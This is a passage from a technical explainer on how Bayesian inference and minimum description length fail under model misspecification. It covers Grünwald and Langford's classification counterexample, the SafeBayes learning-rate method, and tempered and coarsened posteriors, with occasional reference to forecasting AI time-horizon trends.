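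For full Bayes, Grünwald and Langford derive an upper bound of H(μ) on the error rate from the guarantee on total log loss. Whenever the averaged forecast picks the wrong label, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, and so loses at least 1 bit. Its total loss is only slightly larger than the good classifier's, so it cannot make many more than mH(μ) mistakes on m examples. The bound is loose, since at μ = 20% it allows an error rate of 72%, worse than a coin toss, and it falls below 50% only if the best classifier errs on less than 11% of examples. It also applies only to the average over the whole sequence, so the error rate could still be higher at particular moments.

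### A rule that succeeds with the same prior

The prior and the data contain enough information to find the good classifier. A different rule, which minimizes a quantity called the Occam's Razor Bound, finds it:

error rate on past examples + √[(ln(1/P(c)) + ln m) / (2m)]

Here P(c) is the prior probability of classifier c. With 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.22 for the good classifier and 0.49 for the lucky one, whose perfect record no longer makes up for its tiny prior. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule's error rate converges to the lowest error rate of any classifier on the list, provided that the prior gives every classifier a positive probability and the examples are independent.

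The rule works because it assumes nothing about how errors arise. With high probability, the bound holds for all classifiers at once, so a classifier with a low bound has a low error rate. Bayes and MDL instead assume constant noise, and under that assumption a classifier with no errors gains 0.722 bits per example over one with 20% errors. The drawback of the Occam's Razor Bound is that it selects a classifier and limits its error rate but gives no probability for the next label.

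Zhu and Srebro get the same consistency from the MDL formula by multiplying the classifier's description length by about √m. A constant multiplier, however large, leaves some excess error in the worst case, and one that grows as fast as m can make the prior outweigh the data. Weighting the prior more heavily in this way amounts to using a tempered posterior.

### How much depends on the prior

The size of the effect depends on the prior's heavy tail. If the prior probability of classifier k falls like 1/k^d, identifying a lucky classifier takes d times as many bits, and the construction works only for μ′ below H(μ)/(2d). With d = 2 and μ = 20%, the limit is 18%, which is below μ, so the example fails. It still works for good classifiers with error rates below about 16%. At μ = 5%, the selected classifier can still have an error rate of 7.2%. Some inconsistency remains possible for every fixed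 d, but as d grows, the good classifier's error rate must be lower. A prior that halves from each classifier to the next blocks this argument, because identifying classifier number 2^(0.7m) would then take 2^(0.7m) bits instead of 0.7m.

A heavy-tailed prior can be a reasonable choice. Rissanen's universal prior for the whole numbers has a heavy tail. When a list of hypotheses has no natural grouping, standard MDL theory recommends a code whose length grows as slowly as possible down the list, and these are the codes that fail here. If the true distribution is on a countable list (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), the choice of code stops mattering as data accumulate, but under misspecification it continues to matter however much data there is.

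Bayes and MDL can fail even when the prior over classifiers is objectively correct. Grünwald and Langford consider a version in which a random draw from the forecaster's own prior decides which classifier is the good one, and both methods fail whatever the draw. The error lies in turning the classifiers into probability models. In *Suboptimality of MDL and Bayes in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald identifies this step as the cause of the problem.

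### Bayesian replies

A Bayesian can object that the method was never meant for false models. Grünwald and Langford reply that people apply it to false models all the time, because they rarely know how the noise in a classification problem arises. Some Bayesians accept the general point. *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019), though not a response to this theorem, grants that no model is perfect and that any model will produce ridiculous inferences if pushed hard enough.

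The forecaster could avoid the problem by letting the error rate vary with the input. In a variant of the example, the good classifier errs on 28.6% of hard examples and on no easy ones, which makes it the best possible predictor. The model's only mistake is then the constant error rate, yet Bayes and MDL still fail. Bayesian methods for decision trees, which sort inputs into groups by a series of questions, usually avoid this mistake by giving each group its own error rate. But a forecaster who doesn't know how the noise varies would need a prior over all possible classifiers and noise patterns, and with such a large class may need far more data to make useful predictions.

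To check whether Bayesians would really use their conversion, Grünwald and Langford described the classifiers to three of them and asked how they would proceed. All three proposed that conversion, though three people are a small sample. Grünwald and Langford also acknowledge that the conversion is mostly used for classifiers with continuous outputs, such as neural networks, not for those that output only yes or no.

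Another possible repair is to put a prior on all mixtures of the models. Consistency theorems suggest that the posterior would then converge, but it may converge on a mixture that classifies badly. Grünwald and Langford give an example with three classifiers. For each data point, one classifier, picked at random, is right, and the other two both output the result of the same coin toss. Each classifier therefore errs one third of the time. The mixture with the lowest log loss weights them equally, which lowers the loss from 0.92 to 0.79 bits per data point. But this mixture predicts the majority label, which is wrong half the time, because whenever the classifiers disagree, the one in the minority is right.

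Bayes and MDL aim at low log loss, but the theorem does not depend on counting mistakes, because the posterior fails to concentrate on the pseudo-true model, which has the lowest expected log loss on the list. Grünwald (2010), in *Safe learning*, restates the result in those terms, with a model that has a prior of one half and lies within a small KL divergence of the truth. Suitable choices of μ and μ′ make that divergence as small as one likes, so the best model may be almost correct.

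The guarantee on total log loss still holds here. On the next easy example, the lucky classifiers agree and are right. On the next hard one, they split about evenly, so their average gives each label a probability near one half and loses about 1 bit. Across easy and hard examples, the averaged forecast loses about 0.70 bits per example, slightly less than the good classifier. But someone who selects a lucky classifier and believes its estimated error rate will be almost certain of every label and get about 35% of them wrong.

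Some subjective Bayesians reject the question of what happens with unlimited data. A commenter on Grünwald's 2007 blog post *It's MDL Jim, but not as we know it* argued that only beliefs about a finite number of observations are meaningful, so the notion of a consistent prior has no place. Another commenter, evidently the statistician Radford Neal, noted that a Bayesian who wants consistency can use only priors that are consistent, and that practical priors are always a compromise with limited time and computing power. Both replies concern the post's claim that MDL is safer than Bayes when the model class contains the truth. They don't help a forecaster whose model class excludes the truth, and Grünwald says in the post that both methods can fail in that case.

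Supporters of minimum message length, a method related to MDL, have claimed that it avoids this failure. In *MML, Hybrid Bayesian Network Graphical Models*, Dowe (2010) writes that the method's convergence to the correct answer "appears to generalise" to misspecified models, and cites Grünwald and Langford's discussion along with earlier work of his own. That discussion gives the claim little support. Grünwald and Langford report a referee's suggestion that minimum message length might be consistent in the example, but they suspect otherwise and leave the question open.

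### Earlier examples with the truth on the list

Statisticians already knew that Bayesian inference could fail with unlimited data, even for a correct model. In 1986 Diaconis and Freedman gave examples that *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) revisits. In one, the forecaster estimates the centre of a distribution whose shape is also unknown. The prior for the centre is normal, and the prior for the shape starts from the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. For some true shapes centred on zero, the posterior keeps swinging between two values, one on each side of zero, instead of settling at zero.

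Grünwald and Langford compare their result with Diaconis and Freedman's by the prior that each requires. In Diaconis and Freedman's examples, the class is uncountable, and the prior probability of the region within a KL divergence ε of the truth shrinks exponentially in 1/ε. Failure is unsurprising there from an MDL perspective, because a code with such a prior does not compress the data, and MDL theory excludes such codes. Grünwald and Langford's result is weaker in that it requires the model to be wrong, which Diaconis and Freedman's does not, but stronger in that the prior on the best model can be as close to 1 as one likes.

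A 1998 example by Barron is closer to theirs. The model class contains the truth and the prior gives reasonable weight to distributions near it, yet the posterior goes wrong. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) traces this to a large prior weight on distributions that persistently fit the observed data too well, the same kind of overfitting as in the classification example. A 1949 theorem by Doob implies that the posterior on a countable list that includes the truth eventually concentrates on the truth, so Barron's example needs an uncountable class. The classifiers form a countable list, so they can fail only because the model is misspecified.

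Even with a correct model, consistency does not guarantee accuracy at any particular sample size. Zhu and Srebro show that for any number of examples, however large, there is a correctly specified problem on which MDL has a clearly higher error rate than the best classifier. More data would eventually close the gap on that problem, but a forecaster cannot tell in advance how much more is needed.

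### How far the result reaches

The theorem proves that an example exists but does not show how often anything like it occurs. Grünwald and Langford agree that nobody is likely to meet their exact example in practice. They present it as a reason to find out which kinds of misspecification are dangerous.

The example uses an unusually rich class of classifiers, whose members can produce every possible pattern of labels for any number of data points. With a finite list, or any class without this property, the posterior eventually concentrates on the best classifier. The example is also unusual because its bad classifiers succeed or fail independently on hard data points, which gives unlimited separate chances for a lucky fit. In practice, competing models often make similar errors, as two exponential curves with nearly the same growth rate do, so a long list of them offers far fewer independent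 chances than its length suggests.

Specific priors can also do much better than the worst one. In *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, Manoj and Srebro (2023) study a rule that picks the shortest computer program that reproduces all the training labels, including the wrong ones. With the worst prior, fitting every label can push the error rate arbitrarily close to 100%. When program length defines the prior, they prove an upper limit on the error rate. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, that limit is 39.4%, the same as Zhu and Srebro found for ordinary MDL in the worst case.

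Bayes can still perform badly with a finite list of classifiers when the sample is small. Grünwald and Langford's analysis implies that with n classifiers, Bayes can do worse than the Occam's Razor Bound as long as there are fewer than log₂ n examples, which is about 20 for a million classifiers. A forecaster who compares two or three growth curves for AI time horizons has far too few curves for this to matter. The greater risk is that all the curves are wrong in the same way.

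The mechanism is more relevant to someone who tries out many forecasting rules. If 2,048 unrelated rules each guess 11 yes-or-no outcomes at random, on average one of them should get all 11 right. A prior that accounts for every rule tried gives some protection. If these rules split half the prior equally, each takes 12 bits to identify, whereas a rule that holds the other half and errs 20% of the time needs only about 9 bits in total, 1 to identify it and about 8 to encode the outcomes. But if a forecaster finds the lucky rule first, forgets the other 2,047 and then gives it a prior of one half, it needs only 1 bit and will easily beat the rule that needs 9.

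Grünwald and Langford expected a similar but less dramatic failure in regression, where the forecaster predicts a number instead of a label. Grünwald and van Ommen later looked for this failure in simulations.

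## Regression simulations and the Safe Bayesian method

Grünwald and van Ommen circulated their regression simulations in 2014 and published a shorter version in 2017. They used standard priors and linear regression, a widely used model. The posterior favoured poor models for a long time, although the class contained a much better one with substantial prior weight. As a repair, they proposed the Safe Bayesian method, or SafeBayes, which uses the data to determine how strongly to update.

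### Points that fit too well

In the simplest simulation, each data point depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is normal noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The forecaster considers polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50. The right answer is a flat line at zero, the simplest of these models, so the forecaster's only mistake is assuming that the noise has the same variance at every x.

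Grünwald and van Ommen found that the points at (0, 0) cause the failure, even though they lie exactly on the right line. They call these points in-liers, by contrast with outliers. With 100 points, about half of them in-liers, the averaged forecast bent towards the noise instead of staying flat. The same forecaster did very well when trained only on the noisy points.

A rough calculation shows why in-liers favour complex models. When a regression estimates its own noise variance, its highest log-likelihood is −(n/2) × ln(residual variance), plus a constant. In ordinary data, k useless coefficients remove about k/n of the squared residuals by fitting noise. Here only half the points have residuals to remove, so the same coefficients remove about 2k/n, but the factor n/2 still includes all the points. With 100 points and 40 useless coefficients, the expected gain in log-likelihood is more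 than 80 nats, compared with about 26 nats in ordinary data. A prior that penalizes complexity enough for ordinary data may therefore be too weak here.

The main simulations used up to 50 independent covariates (input variables) instead of powers of x. Only the first four affected y, each with a coefficient of 0.1. In one version the noise had a constant variance of 1/40, as the model assumes. In the other, half the points were in-liers and the rest had a noise variance of 1/20, which keeps the average variance at 1/40. Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs.

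With constant noise, standard Bayes predicted well, found the right four covariates and estimated its own accuracy correctly. With in-liers, the posterior moved to larger and larger models as data arrived. Up to about 100 observations, the squared error was about three times that of the best model, and larger than the posterior implied. The posterior settled on the right covariates only after about 150 observations.

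When Grünwald and van Ommen raised the limit to 100 covariates, the results with constant noise hardly changed, but recovery with in-liers took much longer. This suggests that the posterior would never recover if there were no limit, though simulations cannot test that. For any finite limit, a theorem by De Blasi and Walker guarantees eventual recovery. *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”* proves that the theorem's condition fails when the limit is infinite, which leaves permanent failure possible but unproven.

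Adding models can therefore do more harm than the guarantee on total log loss suggests. A growth curve for AI time horizons with two or three parameters lacks the dozens of spare coefficients that this failure requires. But a forecaster who adds many flexible curves to avoid missing the true shape could reintroduce the problem if the noise assumptions are wrong.

### One large model instead of many

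The failure also occurs when there is only one model. In a second set of simulations, Grünwald and van Ommen used ridge regression, which keeps all 50 coefficients in a single model and shrinks them towards zero. With in-liers, standard Bayes again predicted badly and was overconfident. It eventually recovered, but its coefficient estimates remained very poor until it had about 300 observations.

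Grünwald and van Ommen also varied the data to see how much the result depends on exact in-liers. When only a quarter of the points were in-liers, the errors were smaller and recovery was faster. When the in-liers had some scatter of their own, a fifth as wide as that of the other points, the failure was smaller but still occurred. When the four real coefficients were ten times larger, recovery came earlier, shortly after 50 observations, presumably because the signal was stronger relative to the noise.

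Most changes to the prior did not help. One exception was a prior based on published guidelines by Raftery and colleagues, which is much less informative for larger models. It worked well when half the points were in-liers, but when three-quarters were, squared errors were about 20 times larger than before. Fixing the noise variance well above its best value also prevented the failure in model averaging, though a forecaster would have to know what counts as too high.

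### Better log loss and worse predictions

These results look inconsistent with the guarantee on total log loss, which keeps the averaged forecast close to the best model in the class. For any single linear model with noise variance σ², the expected log loss is

(expected squared error) / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

A single model with close to the lowest possible log loss must therefore also have close to the lowest possible squared error. But the formula does not hold for an average of several models, because the average can differ from every model in it.

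Each model in the class assumes equal noise everywhere. In the polynomial example, the curves with posterior weight agree at x = 0, where half the data lie, and disagree elsewhere, so their average has lower variance at zero than away from it. *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified* (Van Ommen, 2015) plots this forecast after 50 data points. Its variance is far below that of the best single model at x = 0 and only slightly below it elsewhere. The average captures the unequal noise, which no single model can express, but its central prediction is wrong almost everywhere except at zero.

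The log loss can improve while the predictions get worse, as in this example with invented numbers. The best single model has a variance of 1, so the noisy points have a true variance of 2. All the models with posterior weight assume a variance of 0.1 and predict the in-liers exactly. At the noisy points, their predictions are normally distributed with variance 0.9 around a value that is off by 1. The averaged forecast therefore has a variance of 0.1 at the in-liers and 1 at the noisy points. The table gives log losses in nats relative to a common baseline, so they can be negative.

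| Forecast | Log loss at in-liers | Log loss at noisy points | Average log loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Averaged forecast | −1.15 | 1.50 | 0.17 | 1.50 |
| One model drawn from the posterior | −1.15 | 18.35 | 8.60 | 1.95 |

The averaged forecast has a lower log loss than the best model because its gain at the in-liers outweighs its loss at the noisy points. But its squared error is 50% higher. It is also overconfident, since its variances imply an average squared error of 0.55 but the actual average is 1.50.

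Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a code based on the averaged forecast compresses the data more than a code based on any single model could. In one of their runs, the averaged forecast led the best model by more than 30 nats after about 90 observations. If the model and prior were right, the chance that the averaged forecast would lead a model drawn from the prior by K nats or more would be at most e^(−K). For 30 nats that is less than one in ten trillion, so such a lead is very strong evidence that the model or prior is wrong.

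Hypercompression requires a blend of models that is closer to the truth than any single model. In the invented example of steady and accelerating growth, a fixed blend matched the true chance of a jump exactly, while neither hypothesis did. If the best single model is better than every blend, Grünwald and van Ommen call the misspecification benign, and any learning rate below 1 should work. Misspecification is always benign when the model class contains all blends of its members, but for ordinary regression such a class would have to allow noise of almost any shape.

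The same problem affects MDL, which treats a short code as a sign that the model has captured a regularity in the data. Under hypercompression, the code is shorter than any single model in the class could achieve, so its length is weak evidence of how good those models are.

### Measuring disagreement within the posterior

In the table, the averaged forecast has a log loss of 0.17 nats, while a model drawn at random from the posterior has an expected log loss of 8.60. The difference, 8.43 nats, is the mixability gap. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the models with posterior weight assign the same probability to what happened. A large gap means that the forecast's low log loss comes from averaging models that disagree.

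A forecaster can compute the gap from the data because, unlike hypercompression, it does not require knowing the best model. Grünwald and van Ommen prove that a Bayesian who trusts the model and prior should expect the sum of the gaps to grow very slowly, roughly like a power of log n. The proof covers countable lists of models whose probabilities never differ by more than a fixed factor. Their regression models do not meet that condition, so the theorem supports only the general idea.

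Adding up the gaps can reveal a problem that is not visible in the current posterior. Take a fair coin and two hypotheses, that it lands heads 20% or 80% of the time. As in Yang and Zhu's coin example, one hypothesis usually has nearly all the probability, and the gap for the next toss is then close to zero. But whenever heads and tails are tied, the two hypotheses are equally probable, and the next toss adds 0.22 nats to the total. This happens about 25 times in the first 1,000 tosses, and the number of ties grows with the square root of the number of tosses. The total gap therefore grows much faster than the forecaster should expect.

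### How SafeBayes chooses a learning rate

SafeBayes uses a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power η, the learning rate. A value of 1 gives ordinary Bayes, and smaller values give the data less weight relative to the prior. The algorithm chooses η as follows:

1. List some candidate values. The main simulations used 25, from 1 down to 1/256, each about a fifth smaller than the one before.
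2. For each η, go through the data in order. Before each new point, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier points only.
3. Work out the log loss of every model on the new point, average these losses using the tempered posterior, and add the result to a running total for that η.
4. After the last point, keep the η with the lowest total. If several tie, keep the largest.

In the third step, SafeBayes averages the models' log losses, whereas an ordinary Bayesian calculation would average their forecasts first and then take the log loss of the average. Averaging the losses removes the benefit of blending forecasts, because no single model has a lower expected loss than the pseudo-true model. The total can therefore be low only if most of the posterior weight is on models that are good individually.

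The total is also the sum of two parts. A very small η raises one part by making the forecaster learn slowly, while a large η can raise the other, the mixability gap, by leaving the posterior on models that disagree. With 50 covariates, in-liers and 100 observations, the gap jumped at about η = 0.5, and SafeBayes chose a value near 0.4 in most runs. It also chose about 0.4 in the polynomial example.

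A second version of SafeBayes scores, at each step, the single model whose parameters are the posterior averages. In ridge regression, it had smaller squared errors than the original but overestimated them, while the original estimated its own errors more accurately. Grünwald and van Ommen found neither version clearly better.

Both versions did well with in-liers. They needed about twice as many observations as with constant noise to reach the same squared error, as expected when half the points carry little information. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 covariates hardly affected their results. With constant noise, SafeBayes was slightly worse than standard Bayes in model averaging.

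In ridge regression, SafeBayes beat standard Bayes even when the model was correct, which surprised Grünwald and van Ommen. They traced this to the prior, under which coefficients would typically be much larger than the true ones. When they drew the true coefficients from the prior, standard Bayes did at least as well as SafeBayes. Part of the benefit of a low learning rate η can come from correcting a poor prior, so a low η does not by itself prove that the model is wrong.

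### Why the usual ways of choosing fail

A Bayesian would naturally treat η as another unknown and learn it from the data. Empirical Bayes, a common way to do this, picks the η that gives the data the highest probability, which is the same as minimizing the total log loss of the averaged forecast. With in-liers, hypercompression makes that loss lowest near η = 1, so empirical Bayes picks roughly the value that causes the problem.

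Ridge regression provides a direct test, because a learning rate of η gives the same coefficient estimates as standard Bayes with the shrinkage penalty set to 1/η. Empirical Bayes, a standard way to choose that penalty, was the best method in the simulation with constant noise but did very badly with in-liers.

Grünwald and van Ommen also tried common alternatives to Bayesian model selection. AIC and BIC score each model by its fit minus a penalty for its number of parameters, and cross-validation scores it on data left out of the fit. AIC and one form of cross-validation did about as badly as standard Bayes and recovered less well. BIC and tenfold cross-validation eventually found the right model, but leave-one-out cross-validation still often selected too many covariates. None of these methods matched SafeBayes with fewer than 150 observations, and their errors rose before falling.

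Cross-validation with squared error was a much better way to choose η, and it did about as well as SafeBayes. Cross-validation with the log loss of the averaged forecast failed badly, even though it also scored predictions on held-out data. Testing on held-out data therefore doesn't protect forecasters if their score doesn't match the purpose of the forecast.

### What a lower learning rate cannot repair

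The theory behind SafeBayes is incomplete. Grünwald proved in 2012 that SafeBayes finds the best model if the probabilities that any two models give to an outcome never differ by more than a fixed factor. Normal regression models break this condition. The proof also uses an average of the posteriors at every sample size so far. Later work by Grünwald and Mehta shows that a small enough η will work under weaker conditions, but not that SafeBayes will find it. Grünwald and van Ommen say that relying on SafeBayes to find it "requires a leap of faith".

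The chosen η also depends on the order of the observations. This matters less for a time series, which has a natural order.

Changing the learning rate cannot add a missing model. In the earlier example of straight lines fitted to an accelerating trend, SafeBayes would at best find the pseudo-true line, and its forecast would still fall far below the curve. A lower η also does not help if the prior puts too little weight near the best model. For someone who wants to understand the data, Grünwald and van Ommen recommend using SafeBayes mainly as a diagnostic and treating an η well below 1 as a reason to revise the model.

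The model's log loss must also suit the forecast's purpose. A linear model with normal noise estimates the mean of y. A forecaster who wants the smallest absolute error needs the median, which may be quite different, and must change the likelihood as well as η. It is also unclear whether intervals from these posteriors have a general meaning under misspecification. SafeBayes is designed to estimate average squared error correctly, which is a weaker property than coverage.

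Grünwald and van Ommen argue that the view that Bayes' rule needs no additions, which a strict Bayesian may hold, does not explain why Bayesian methods so often succeed with models that are plainly wrong.

A more practical objection is that someone who only wants small squared errors could minimize them directly, with a penalty for complexity, as the lasso does. The lasso is a regression method that shrinks many coefficients to exactly zero. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that such methods are "totally fine" for that purpose. They defend SafeBayes for cases where the forecaster also wants an estimate of the forecast's accuracy, or where the problem is hard to express without a probability model.

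### Evidence beyond the original simulations

Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen" and accept that an analyst would probably notice the in-liers in a plot. They say further study is needed to determine whether similar failures occur in real data.

Further simulations extend the result to other models. De Heide's *Master thesis project proposal* cites a 2020 paper by De Heide, Kirichenko, Grünwald and Mehta as evidence that Bayesian inference can also behave badly in generalized linear regression, which covers outcomes such as counts and yes-or-no answers. The proposal is to test whether the same thing happens in nonparametric regression, where the number of parameters is not fixed in advance, and whether a small enough η fixes it. Grünwald is an author of the classification theorem, the original simulations and the 2020 paper, so a replication by an unconnected group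 would add more evidence than another study by the same group of researchers.

The results on real data are mixed. In a 2013 master's thesis, Jansen tested a hybrid of two versions of SafeBayes on several datasets, and standard Bayes did somewhat better on most of them. Grünwald and van Ommen note that this hybrid also did poorly on their in-lier data, so they do not count the result as a proper test of SafeBayes. The result still suggests that standard Bayes can perform well on ordinary data.

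De Heide's 2016 master's thesis was more favourable to SafeBayes. Describing its results, Grünwald and van Ommen report that a version of SafeBayes performed about as well on real datasets as the standard lasso tuned by cross-validation, and in some cases significantly better than the Bayesian lasso. These comparisons support SafeBayes as a practical method, but they don't show whether hypercompression caused the Bayesian lasso's weaker results.

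The test closest to forecasting comes from work on combining experts' predictions, where Mallet independently proposed essentially the same algorithm. Devaine and colleagues (2013) applied it to forecasts of electricity consumption in Slovakia and France, and Grünwald and van Ommen describe the results as excellent. Those forecasts were hourly or half-hourly, so the algorithm had many outcomes from which to learn η, whereas METR's trend in time horizons has very few.

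## Tempered and coarsened posteriors

SafeBayes is one of several methods for setting the learning rate η of a tempered posterior. Other statisticians temper for different reasons, for example to make 95% intervals contain the truth 95% of the time or to allow for slightly corrupted data, and they arrive at different values of η. They share the definition

P_η(θ | D) ∝ P(D | θ)^η × P(θ)

where θ is a parameter or a model and ∝ means "proportional to".

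Estimating the mean of normal data shows what η does. If the prior for the mean is normal with mean m and variance τ², and n observations have average x̄ and known variance σ², the tempered posterior is also normal:

Variance = 1 / (1/τ² + ηn/σ²)

Centre = Variance × (m/τ² + ηn x̄/σ²)

The only change from ordinary Bayes is that ηn replaces n. Suppose m = 0, τ² = 1, σ² = 4, and 12 observations average 1. Ordinary Bayes gives a centre of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.50. With η = 1/3, the 12 observations count as 4, so the centre is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.71.

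Tempering has the same effect as assuming a noise variance of σ²/η, so it corrects this model exactly if the model's only fault is assuming too little noise. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, where the model assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 100, setting η = 0.01 raises the coverage from 16% to 95%.

When a forecaster compares separate models, η multiplies the log Bayes factor. Setting η below 1 slows the posterior's swings between equally wrong models but does not stop them. In Yang and Zhu's example, the coin is fair and the two hypotheses are 40% and 60% heads. With 1,000 tosses, ordinary Bayes gives one hypothesis a posterior probability above 99% in 73% of datasets. Setting η = 0.5 reduces that share to 47%, but with a million tosses and the same η it rises to 98%.

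### The argument from loss functions

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, derive posteriors of this form without assuming that any model is true. They start from someone who wants the value of θ with the lowest expected loss. For absolute error that value is the median, and no model of the data is needed to define it. They then treat the choice of a posterior as a decision, and look for the distribution ν that minimizes

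(average loss on the data under ν) + (KL divergence of ν from the prior)

The solution is the prior multiplied by e^(−loss), rescaled to add up to one. It is the ordinary Bayesian posterior when the loss is log loss, and the tempered posterior when the loss is η times the log loss. Updating on two observations together should give the same answer as updating on them one after the other, and Bissiri and colleagues prove that, within a broad family of divergences, only the KL divergence meets this requirement.

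The derivation also gives the prior a meaning when every model is false. The prior represents beliefs about which parameter value has the lowest expected loss, and such a value can exist whether or not the model is true. This partly answers Grünwald's objection that a prior over false models amounts to belief in something known to be false.

It is a weaker argument for setting η below 1. Multiplying a loss by ten does not change which θ minimizes it, but it does change the posterior. Wu and Martin conclude that a learning rate belongs in the formula whenever the model may be wrong. Bissiri and colleagues, however, write that log loss leaves no weight to choose, even when the model is only a stand-in for an unknown truth. They discuss weights mainly for other losses. One of their proposals sets the expected loss from a single observation equal to the expected loss from the prior. For squared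 error and a normal prior, the weight is then 1/(2σ²), where σ² is the data's actual variance. A correct normal model would use the same weight. With a flat prior the weight is zero, and they advise against using the proposal in that case.

### Large samples

For a correct model, theorems about ordinary Bayes usually require enough prior probability near the truth and a limit on the size of the model class. According to Wu and Martin, Walker and Hjort showed in 2001 that any η below 1 removes the need for the limit on size. Intuitively, posteriors go wrong by favouring models that track the data too closely, and a lower η makes them favour such models less. That should cover cases such as Barron's example of overfitting with a correct model. Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2019), among others, extended this work to the speed of convergence, where tempering allows simpler proofs and slightly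 faster rates. But Walker and Hjort's result holds even with an η of 0.99, so it does not justify discounting the data heavily.

When the model is wrong, tempering changes the width of the posterior but not its centre. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023), in *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation*, study smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, for which the tempered posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with covariance V⁻¹/(ηn), where V is the curvature of the expected log loss. They prove that the tempered posterior's mean has the same limiting distribution as the maximum likelihood estimate for any η. Raising a likelihood to the power η does not change where it peaks, so the pseudo-true model stays the same too.

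A related theorem by Avella Medina and colleagues supports widening the posterior. According to *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors*, which applies tempering to patterns of mutations in DNA, the theorem shows that tempering a wrong model's posterior brings it closer, in KL divergence, to the posterior that a more flexible, correct model would have given. A more flexible model is usually less certain, and tempering imitates some of that uncertainty.

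### Coarsening

A fixed η widens intervals by a constant factor, so they still shrink to zero width as data accumulate. This is wrong if the data have a small bias that more observations will not remove. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) proposes a method for this case.

Coarsening treats the observed data as a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that the model did produce. Ordinary Bayes conditions on the two datasets being equal, while the coarsened posterior conditions only on their being close, meaning that some distance between their distributions is less than a tolerance R. Since R isn't known exactly, it is given an exponential prior with mean 1/α.

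If the distance is KL divergence, tempering gives a good approximation. For nearly equal distributions, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the unknown corruption acts like normal noise with variance proportional to 1/α. Sampling noise has variance proportional to 1/n, and the two variances add up:

1 / (effective sample size) = 1/n + 1/α

η = (effective sample size) / n = 1 / (1 + n/α)

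Miller and Dunson derive this for data with finitely many possible outcomes and extend it to other data by a heuristic argument. With α = 50, the results are:

| Observations | η | Observations the data count as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.833 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 0.333 | 33.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 47.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 49.8 |

A thousand observations count as about 48, and more data can never raise the total above 50. The method has little effect on small samples. The 11 record-setting systems in METR's trend, for example, would count as 9 observations.

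The user chooses α from the amount of corruption they expect. Shifting a normal distribution by 0.2 standard deviations produces a KL divergence of 0.2²/2 = 0.02, so someone who expects a shift of about that size would set α = 1/0.02 = 50. With a flat prior, the coarsened posterior's 95% interval for the mean then always extends at least 0.28 standard deviations (1.96/√50) either side of the estimate, which is enough to cover the shift. A tempered posterior with a fixed η of 0.25 starts with wider intervals than ordinary Bayes, but after about 384 observations they extend less than 0.2 standard deviations either side.

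Miller and Dunson first test the idea on a coin, comparing the hypothesis that it is fair with one that allows any bias. They set α to 1,250, which tolerates shifts of about 2 percentage points. If 51% of 100,000 tosses come up heads, ordinary Bayes gives the fair coin a probability of about one in two million, while the coarsened posterior gives it about 96%. At 56% heads, the coarsened probability falls to about 0.4%, so the method can still reject the fair coin when the discrepancy is larger.

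Coarsening also limits overconfidence when wrong models fit equally well. For the fair coin with hypotheses of 40% and 60%, setting α = 50 means that one of the hypotheses gets a posterior probability above 99% in well under 1% of datasets, however many tosses they contain. The posterior odds move back towards 1:1 as the number of tosses grows.

In their harder regression simulation, the outcome is a slightly curved function of one variable, but the model allows only straight lines and includes four other, correlated variables. As the sample grows from 100 to 50,000, ordinary Bayes gives non-zero coefficients to more and more variables to fit the curve, while the coarsened posterior, with α = 50, continues to favour the right number of variables. At 10,000 observations, the ordinary 95% intervals miss the true values of three of the six coefficients, including the constant, and the coarsened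 intervals contain all six. But the coarsened interval for the one variable that matters is much wider than it needs to be.

This works because of how model selection balances fit against complexity. The penalty for an extra parameter grows like ½ log n, while the gain in fit from using it to compensate for a small flaw in the model grows like n, so with enough data the gain always exceeds the penalty. Coarsening stops both the penalty and the gain from growing once n is well above α.

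Miller and Dunson chose α for the regression using their knowledge of the true curve, which they call "cheating", so the result favours the method in that respect. In a time-series simulation with 10,000 observations, they varied α and found that any value from about 100 to 1,200 put most of the probability on the right model. A user who doesn't know how wrong the model is may have to search for a suitable value. Li, Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, note that this can require running a slow simulation-based calculation dozens of times. They report that coarsening was robust in many of their experiments, but that it lacks formal guarantees of correctness and can fail in simple situations.

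Tempering also discounts every observation equally. If 99 observations average zero and one faulty observation is 100, the overall average is 1, and with a flat prior the tempered posterior is centred on 1 for any η. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) develops a method that weights observations individually, so it can reduce the influence of the faulty one. The method is related to coarsening in that, for large samples, it approximately maximizes the probability that data from the model would be close to the observed data. Close means a small total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

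### Choosing η from the data

Several methods estimate η without needing the size of the corruption as an input. Estimating a normal mean is a simple test of these methods. If the model assumes a standard deviation of σ and the true value is σ*, correct coverage requires η = (σ/σ*)², which is 0.25 when the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one.

Holmes and Walker (2017) match the expected gain in information. They choose η so that a tempered update on real data changes the prior as much, on average, as an ordinary update would if the model were true. Their measure of change is proportional to η², which leads to

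η = √(expected gain if the model were true / expected gain with real data)

For a normal mean, the square root keeps the formula's value from falling below σ/σ*, which is 0.5 in the example. A wider prior moves the value towards 1. Even at 0.5, the 95% intervals have only about 83% coverage in large samples.

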